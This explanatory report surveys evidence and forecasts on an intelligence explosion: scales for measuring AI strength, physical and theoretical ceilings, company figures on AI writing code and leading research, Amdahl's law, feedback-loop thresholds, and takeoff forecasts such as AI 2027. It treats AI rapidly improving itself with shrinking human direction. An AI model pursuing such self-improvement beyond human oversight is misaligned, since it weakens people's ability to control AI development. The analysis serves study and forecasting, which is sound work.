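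Suppose a program is rated 400 points above the human record. On the Elo scale, its lead is a fifth of the distance between a beginner and a champion. On the strength scale, the program is ten times as strong as the champion, so its lead is nine times the beginner-to-champion distance. Two people may therefore expect the same results from the program's games even if one calls it slightly superhuman and the other calls it vastly superhuman.

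Ord warns that overall measures of AI progress have the same problem. One reasonable scale can show diminishing returns while another shows increasing returns. If a system's reliability rises from 99% to 99.9% and then to 99.99%, the second gain is a tenth of the first. But the average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, so on that measure the second gain is ten times the first.

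Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Ord reports that Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn many skills efficiently. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would play 182,500 games, and AlphaZero played about 240 times as many in a single training run. It played chess far better than any person, but arguably learned it less efficiently than a gifted child would.

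The finding that programs passed the best humans is secure, because changing the scale used to measure playing strength doesn't change who wins. Claims that progress sped up or slowed down after that point are much less secure, because they depend on the choice of scale. The fossil evidence has a similar weakness, since a steady increase in brain size need not mean a steady increase in intelligence.

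### Where improvement could stop

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human level, at least if we count collectives of many AI systems. A human brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit through the birth canal, but a data centre has neither constraint.

They define a theoretical maximum with the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could simulate. In symbols:

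score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the reward the agent can expect in a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simpler tasks count for more, and ten extra bits of description cut a task's weight by a factor of 1,024. An ideal agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, favours the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the best expected long-term reward.

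No computer can run AIXI, though programs can approximate it. With the simplest approximations, each equal gain in score takes much more computation than the last. AIXI shows that there is a maximum, but not how close a practical machine could get to it.

Physics sets limits too. No signal travels faster than light, and erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100-class chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules each. Even if every operation erased 1,000 bits, the chip would use more than 200,000 times the minimum. Other limits may matter sooner. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on living things or economies have to run in real time when nobody can simulate them accurately. Some problems are too complex to solve exactly with any realistic amount of computation, and for others no general method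 can exist. They add that these limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing.

Ord lists several lower ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of that chip. Training data may lack knowledge that nobody has put into words. Even without these obstacles, self-improvement could stall because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and neither would necessarily come close to the limits of intelligence.

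A ceiling may also be hard to see in advance. The standard growth equation includes diminishing returns but no point at which progress has to stop. Ord shows how to add one with the equation for an S-curve:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here A is the system's ability, k is its initial growth rate, and K is now the ceiling. When A is a thousandth of K, growth is only 0.1% slower than it would be without a ceiling. At a tenth it is 10% slower, and at half, 50% slower. If the ceiling were a thousand times AGI's level, researchers would see almost no sign of it when AGI arrived. If the ceiling were only twice AGI's level, growth would already have halved, but researchers could easily mistake the slowdown for a temporary shortage of chips or data.

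## How much do AI systems speed up AI research today?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Most count code, tasks or hours of computer time. For the second step, how much sooner this work leads to a better model matters more, but that is much harder to measure.

### Who writes the code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs. The company counts the lines of finished code it can trace to Claude. The true share could be a little higher, because the tracing has gaps and some of the other lines come from automatic tools.

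In an earlier interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke too broadly when he said that AI already wrote 90% of the company's code, before adding that this was true of many teams but not all. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that only a minority of teams had reached 90% and that the average was closer to 50%. Redwood Research also guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

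In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026, the company asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller.

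People outside the company report smaller gains. In METR's *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, 349 technical workers gave median estimates that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR sees reasons to doubt even these figures. In 2025 it measured the effect on experienced open-source programmers directly and found that AI made them less productive. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but nobody has published a similar measurement for researchers at a leading AI company.

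Part of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic benefited from the fixes, but they did not free up four years of an engineer's time for other research, because no engineer was going to spend that long on those errors.

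### Experiments with a fixed goal

AI's clearest successes are in tasks with a score. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

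The 52-fold figure is weak evidence about the training of large models. Anthropic explains that the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so comparing models is more informative than the figure itself. Engineers have spent years tuning the code behind the largest models. When AlphaEvolve worked on Gemini's real training code, it cut total training time by 1%.

In a more open-ended project, Anthropic asked Claude agents to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings. They reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or about $22 an hour,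 well below a researcher's pay. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Cunningham and colleagues report that in company tests, recent models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems.

Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in taste and execution, but they studied only four attempts at autonomous research, too few to show how often agents fail. Still, a whole research project tests more of the necessary skills than a race to speed up a program.

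### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's evidence that Claude is developing research judgement is weaker than its headline figure suggests. The company picked 129 moments from sessions in early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. At each moment, the researcher was about to waste time on a detour. Anthropic showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

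These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the best model would do better than the researcher roughly 40% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, since every model faced the same moments, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the people it works with.

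OpenAI's figures show a similar division of labour. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning AI that can complete clearly specified tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to assess agents' work on real tasks from its researchers. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. AI that needs this help is still useful, but these tasks were shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition.

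Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Agent hours are a poor measure of research, though, because an agent that fails for eight hours counts as much as one that succeeds. Only a tiny part of the text the agents produced was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged the results.

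In September 2026, Anthropic tried to combine all these kinds of work into one measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without people. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI at level 3 does large parts of a task under close direction, while at level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

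Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the measure from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. A model could overrate the work of another version of itself, and written records may leave out the conversations in which people decided what to do. A consistent bias would affect the February figure too, so the increase is more reliable than the 26% figure itself.

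### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

When AI speeds up part of a job, the rest still takes as long as before. Computer scientists call the consequence Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose 80% of the work goes ten times faster. What used to take 100 hours now takes 20 hours for the part that AI can't help with and 8 hours for the rest. The whole is 100/28, or about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so the whole could never be more than 5 times as fast.

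| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI's part is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

The formula needs the share of time that the work used to take. The companies' figures are counts of lines of code or ratings of individual pieces of work, so they can't be put directly into the formula. For example, if engineers used to spend a third of their time typing code, a model that wrote all of it instantly would make them only 1.5 times as fast.

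At Anthropic, Claude now writes code faster than people can check it, so human review has become a bottleneck. The company now has another Claude read every proposed change first. In a test on past changes, this automatic reviewer caught about a third of the bugs that had later caused incidents on the company's website. It can therefore take over some of the checking, but people would have to find the other two thirds.

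Anthropic argues that the limit on the speedup may be high even if Claude never learns good judgement. It thinks setting the direction makes up only a single-digit percentage of research, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people kept 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research would go 20 times as fast. But this assumes the work of setting direction stays fixed. Faster experiments produce more results to interpret and more ideas to choose between, and Anthropic says its staff already have far more ideas than they can pursue.

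A faster research staff doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount either, because research also needs experiments and some progress comes from new hardware. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, as when ρ is 0, and the computing power stays the same, the staff who became 3.6 times as fast would improve algorithms √3.6 = 1.9 times as fast. In Genewein and colleagues' figures, algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware adds another 3.75-fold, so effective compute grows about 11-fold. If only the algorithms sped up, it would grow about 30-fold a year, which is 1.4 times as many doublings.

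| | Times as fast |
|---|---|
| 80% of the researchers' work | 10 |
| All of the researchers' work | 3.6 |
| Progress in algorithms | 1.9 |
| Growth of effective compute | 1.4 |

On these assumptions, researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double the overall pace. Anthropic's estimate is higher. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40-fold if the staff poll is right. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds this hard to believe and guesses that a fivefold speedup of researchers would be enough. It says the equivalent figure in a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is about eightfold.

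Much of this disagreement is about what staff mean when they say they are four times as productive. If they mean they finish the same research in a quarter of the time, AI progress should already be much faster. If they mean they produce four times as much code and analysis, some of it of little use, the effect on AI progress could be small.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI could make research twice as fast without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. The acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in AI increases research effort enough to bring the next improvement at least as quickly, even without new staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues have tried to quantify this condition. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score.

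Their calculation can be followed in three steps:

1. Doubling effective compute has historically raised a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points.
2. Algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. To keep up the pace after efficiency doubles, the company therefore needs twice the research effort.
3. The 4.5 points gained from the doubling must supply that extra effort, which works out at about 15% per point on the continuous scale the paper uses.

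Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point has increased productivity by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. They conclude that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

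The 9% is probably too high as an average. The staff poll asked about people's own output, but research also depends on chips and experiments, and the researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The respondents were also describing Mythos Preview, while the calculation uses a different model's score.

However, the recent gain per point may be higher than the average over all 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to grow, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

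The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table still assumes that research effort triples each year and shows how much each ECI point would have to add.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 6-fold | 9% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

A gain of 9% per point would be enough under the tenfold estimate, but the loop would be far too weak under the lowest one. The conclusion that the loop falls short therefore depends on using a middle estimate of algorithmic progress, and the published estimates vary enough to reverse it.

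Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to calculate the gain without asking staff. They use earlier research on how far running a model for longer can make up for less training, which implies that one ECI point is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more artificial researchers. This increase applies only to the part of research effort that AI supplies, which they measure by its share of research spending. To reach the 15% threshold, AI would have to account for about half of that spending if a point is equivalent to 30% more researchers, and all of it if the figure is 15%.

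The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses Cunningham and colleagues' model and concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The spending method gives the same range if running AI accounts for a tenth of research spending, because each ECI point then adds only 1.5% to 3%, and the threshold is 5 to 10 times that.

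| | Based on the staff poll | Based on a tenth of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one ECI point | 9% more research effort | 15–30% more AI labour, or 1.5–3% more research effort |
| Implied gain in research effort over 16 points | 4-fold | 1.3- to 1.6-fold |
| How much stronger the loop would have to be | 1.7 times | 5 to 10 times |
| Main weakness | People may overestimate their own productivity | No company publishes the share of spending |

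For research as a whole, a total gain of 1.3- to 1.6-fold is more plausible than fourfold, because much of the gain from faster programming doesn't turn into faster progress. But the share of spending may be changing too fast for a single figure to be useful. OpenAI reported that the share of research computing used for AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months, which implies that it was at most 1% at the start. A share that can grow this fast could go from a tenth to a half before anyone outside the company knew.

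The value of an ECI point is also uncertain, because it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, and the older one dates from 2023. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden explosion on present evidence.

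### Has the acceleration already begun?

Several people with access to the companies' internal data think AI is already speeding up AI research. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He called for regulation and a broader slowdown (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also warned about the dangers of faster progress. He wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

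METR later investigated the question inside Anthropic, with unusually deep access to the company's data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, summarizes the findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained ECI points about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible, and thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5.

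If the pace of progress doubled, AI may have caused only part of the increase. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused just over half of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.5, so AI made progress about 1.3 times as fast. If AI caused the whole increase, it made progress twice as fast. Across METR's full range, the same calculation gives speedups of 1.1 to 3 times. The lower half of that range fits easily with staff being somewhat less than four times as productive.

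The finding conflicts with Naam's view that progress shows no sign of acceleration, partly because they look at different models. As thezvi points out, the public models alone could show a steady rate with one jump at Mythos Preview. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include models that Anthropic uses internally and has not released. This makes METR's evidence better than anything available to outsiders, but the comparison is fair only if older models are also dated from when they were ready for internal use. If they are dated from their public release, recent progress will look faster than it was.

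In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's Pachocki reports how well each of the company's models predicts text it did not see in training, measured by log-perplexity (lower is better). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki names AI's growing contribution to its own development as one source of change in the pace of progress.

The improvement was uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a large improvement by GPT-6.2. This looks like a sudden acceleration around the time AI agents became useful to researchers. But Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured the models. The company tested them on a small amount of text, and the older models divide text into tokens differently from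 the newer ones.

Perplexity also misses most of what improved during the flat years, when models learned to reason in further training after the main phase and their abilities rose quickly. A steeper fall in perplexity could therefore mean that OpenAI had shifted its effort back to the main phase, or used more chips there, without overall progress speeding up.

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, the loop may not meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which holds the number of people and chips fixed. Both have been growing fast. A company's pace could double once and then stay level until it bought more chips. To distinguish this from self-sustaining acceleration, METR would need to know whether the pace would keep rising without more people or chips.

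METR reported no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is the most important finding in its report for the second step, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. More generally, evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, according to *When AI Builds AI* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET considers that evidence insufficient for forecasting where the research will lead.

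## How long do models and forecasters expect the second step to take?

Several groups have tried to forecast how long the second step will take, despite the thin evidence. Their answers are hard to compare because almost no two forecasts cover the same interval. One starts when AI can write all of a laboratory's code, another when it can do all the research. Some end at superintelligence, others when progress reaches a certain speed.

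### Three years of progress in one

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a detailed simulation of what follows full automation. The simulation starts when an AI company puts its automated researchers to work, with 900 times its former research labour. Davidson and Houlden ask how many years of progress, at the pace of 2020–2024, would fit into one year, rather than how long it would take to reach a set end point.

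They hold computing power constant and assume that half of recent progress came from software, by which they mean algorithms, data and everything else except more computing power. Three years of overall progress in one year therefore requires six years of software progress, since software has to make up for hardware that has stopped growing. They ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

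| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns parameter r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Doublings of the pace when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of progress happened in one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. Davidson and Houlden don't expect thirty years of progress in one year without a major paradigm change.

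The first input matters most to these two results. To get three years of progress in one year, software has to improve six times as fast as before. The range from 2 to 32 covers four doublings, and Davidson and Houlden treat each doubling as equally likely. The part above 6 covers 2.4 of those four doublings, or 60%. So even if the pace never changed after the initial jump, the chance would be about the same as in the full simulation. The table repeats this calculation for their other results.

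| Progress | Initial speed-up alone | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years within one year | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years within one year | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years within four months | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years within four months | 0% | 12% |

Over a whole year, the runs that slow down or reach the ceiling roughly offset the runs that accelerate. Feedback makes a large difference only to the chance of a short, extremely fast burst.

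Estimates of the initial speed-up rest mostly on opinion. When asked directly, five researchers from leading AI companies gave answers implying that software progress would be 10 times as fast. Their separate estimates of each source of the gain implied 28 times, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements. Halving every value in their range would lower the chance of three years of progress in one year from 60% to 35% in the simple calculation.

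The ceiling is even more uncertain. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first automated researcher would take 10²⁸ operations, or 10,000 times as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. They then estimate how far human learning falls short of the best possible. For example, a brain may see far too little data for its size, and people spend only a fraction of their time studying what their work requires. Seven such guesses multiply to between 10⁴ and 10¹⁴. They consider the top figure extremely high and cut it to 10¹⁰.

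In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 years' worth of progress away, r drops below 1 after a sixth of that distance, or less than two years' worth. With median inputs, the acceleration is therefore brief, and most of the gain comes from the initial jump.

Forecasters also have to guess how much of this progress would amount to superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimates that six years' worth of progress, a millionfold rise in effective compute, might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. On that basis, Davidson and Houlden imagine 30 million superintelligent researchers. The chance of making six years of progress in one year lies between their figures for three years of progress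 and ten.

### AI 2027 and its 118 years of research

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario, starts earlier, with a superhuman coder that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer but 30 times as fast and in many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume this coder arrives in March 2027. Their forecast has a definite endpoint, an AI that beats the best human professional at every cognitive task by twice the margin between that professional and the median one. This is a lower bar than DeepMind's definition.

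Two milestones lie in between. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher in everything, and again works faster and in greater numbers. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than any human at research, though not necessarily at other work.

For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need without AI help or extra computing power, and how many times faster AI makes software progress at the start and end of the stage. A simulation combines these estimates. The table compares the simulation's medians with a rough calculation that divides the human time by the geometric mean of the two speed-ups.

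| Stage | Time for people alone | Speed-up, start to end | Rough calculation | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.3 months | About 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 2.9 months | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.6 months | About 2 months |

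Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people alone would need about 118 years to make the whole transition. With AI speeding up the work, their median is about a year, and their 80% interval runs from three months to more than 70 years.

The answer depends heavily on whether the speed-up keeps growing. If it stopped at 25, the last two stages would take 4.6 years instead of about six months. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached 25 by comparing three methods. One gave the 417-fold figure that Davidson and Houlden quote, which felt too high to Kokotajlo and Lifland. The other two relied on small surveys and gave 26 and 24. Their final estimates are that a superhuman researcher speeds up progress 25-fold and a superhuman coder 5-fold, a much smaller gap than 417 to 5.

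Kokotajlo and Lifland get the 19 years by supposing that it takes 10 years of research to build an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and another 5 to match the best. Going from median to best therefore multiplies the total research by 1.5. The step from there to a superintelligent researcher is twice as large, so it multiplies the total by 1.5 twice, from 15 years to 33.75, which adds about 19. If the 5-year guess were 10 instead, each step of the first size would double the total, and the step to superintelligence would raise it from 20 years to 80. That adds 60 years, about three times the original result.

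The last stage is far more uncertain. The 80% interval for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million, which largely explains why the forecast includes some chance of superintelligence arriving after 2100. Forecasters at FutureSearch, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted, expected the first stage to take about 7 months and the second about a year, compared with about 4 months each in the main forecast.

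### A slower model from the same group

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced this forecast. Its transition starts with an "automated coder", an AI that can take over all the coding at a leading AI company, and ends at almost the same point as before. Unlike the two earlier models, it allows computing power to grow, so the transition can continue even if progress from software alone slows down.

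Research taste matters most in the model. Once AI does all the research, the supply of chips limits how many experiments it can run, so further progress depends mainly on choosing better ones. Whether better taste can sustain an acceleration depends on how much more the best researchers get out of each experiment than median researchers do, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

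With median inputs, better research taste alone isn't enough to make AI's contribution to research double faster each time. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, whereas in the *AI 2027* forecast each took about 30% less time than the last. Ten doublings would take 26 times as long as the first at the new rate, compared with 3.2 times as long at the *AI 2027* rate. But the doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% of the simulations they shortened at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*.

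The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to its new estimate of how quickly taste improves. It based that estimate on how fast AI has moved through the human range in other skills. This is a rough guide, because programs took far longer to cross that range in chess than in recognising images.

With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%. The model leaves out automation of chip production and the wider economy, which he thinks could bring superintelligence within three years even if software doesn't accelerate by itself. He also thinks laboratories with many artificial researchers could turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

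Changing how quickly time-horizon doublings get easier could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The start date could also affect how long the second step takes, because the AI Futures Project's fast transitions tend to go with early starts. Among the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerated at least as strongly as *AI 2027*, twice the share in all simulations. Daniel Kokotajlo doubts this link and suggests that a late start could lead to an extremely fast transition, because so much computing power would have built up by then.

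### A tenfold pace in eighteen months

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published a joint warning that AI could soon speed up its own development. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they consider such an explosion far from certain.

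In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that software progress would become ten times as fast as today about a year and a half after full automation of AI R&D, if the returns to research stay at recent levels and nothing else holds progress back. At that speed, what now takes a year would take about five weeks. They don't forecast when superintelligence would arrive.

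The calculation uses the growth equation with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, averages from three areas of AI research, which make r about 1.4. At today's pace, training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and nine of them take about 17 months:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17

The pace is then more than ten times the original, but total progress over the 17 months is smaller than that pace suggests. Nine doublings would have taken 40 months at today's pace, so the 17 months contain about 3.4 years of software progress. If software accounts for half of all progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, that is 1.7 years of overall progress in about 1.4 years.

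A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is above the limit of 1 in Jones's equation, even though Chan and colleagues expect some duplicated work. With the same r but Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, reaching the tenfold pace would take about three years. If r were 1 or less, progress would never reach that pace. The 90% range for r extends below 1 in two of the three areas.

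Another choice makes the calculated time too long. The calculation starts at today's pace of software progress, although Chan and colleagues estimate that a single company could already run the equivalent of at least 2 million top researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. If full automation immediately made software progress 8 times as fast, the same equations would reach the tenfold pace in about two weeks.

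### What researchers say when asked

The nonprofit AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group of researchers in 2023, and 53% of respondents thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*. The survey described a feedback loop in which AI automates most research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast in under five years. Technology as a whole might speed up that much well before or long after AI becomes superintelligent, so the result is only indirect evidence about the second step.

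The answers also depend on the wording. The AI Futures Project reports that the median respondent to the same survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but not to be able to do every job until 2116. If AI could do every task, it could presumably do every job, so the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents hadn't worked out a consistent view.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field et al., 2026) reports interviews that explored opinions in more depth but didn't produce a representative estimate of the interval. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. Company staff see unreleased models, which may make them better informed, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join such companies.

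Forecasting platforms are mostly cited as evidence about the first step. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited an aggregate of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. That forecast does not cover how long superintelligence would take afterwards.

### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Start | Finish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | AI does all of a company's AI research | None; measures progress in the fastest year | About 60% for 3 or more years' progress, 20% for 10 or more |
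| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Median about 1 year; 80% interval from 3 months to over 70 years |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's inputs | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 26% in under 1 year, 43% in under 3 |
| Lifland's own view | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% in under 1 year, 60% in under 3 |
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation, at today's pace | Software progress 10 times as fast | About 1.5 years if r stays near 1.4 |
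| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | AI does most research and development | Technological progress over 10 times as fast, in under 5 years | 53% of respondents think it at least 50% likely |

### Why the answers run from months to never

The forecasts differ partly because they use different start and end points. A forecast that starts with a superhuman coder includes a period when people still direct the research, while Davidson and Houlden's starts after that period. The end point can matter even more. In the *AI 2027* forecast, about 80% of the research time humans would need falls between the superintelligent researcher and full superintelligence. This work takes only about two months if AI has already made progress hundreds of times as fast, but could take decades if that acceleration has failed.

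Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether the feedback from progress to further progress is strong enough. In Burtsev's illustrative model, changing only the strength of this feedback shortens the interval from 72 years to less than half a year.

Models that hold computing power constant exaggerate this difference. If software progress stalls in such a model, nothing else can complete the transition. When the AI Futures Project let computing power grow, both very fast and very slow transitions became less likely.

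Forecasts of a transition lasting decades usually depend on limits outside software. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a slow cycle in which AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the new chips to get smarter again. Better algorithms could make some of those chips unnecessary, unless a shortage of experiments slows algorithmic progress too. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that a software-based intelligence explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. If they are right, the explosion would end long before superintelligence is reached in any of the models, and further progress would be limited by the pace of new hardware.

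### Shared authors and shared surveys

The forecasts of roughly a year or two are less independent than they look. Tom Davidson worked on both the Forethought simulation and the joint paper of September 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on both *AI 2027* and the model that replaced it. Lifland also commented on Davidson and Houlden's paper before publication.

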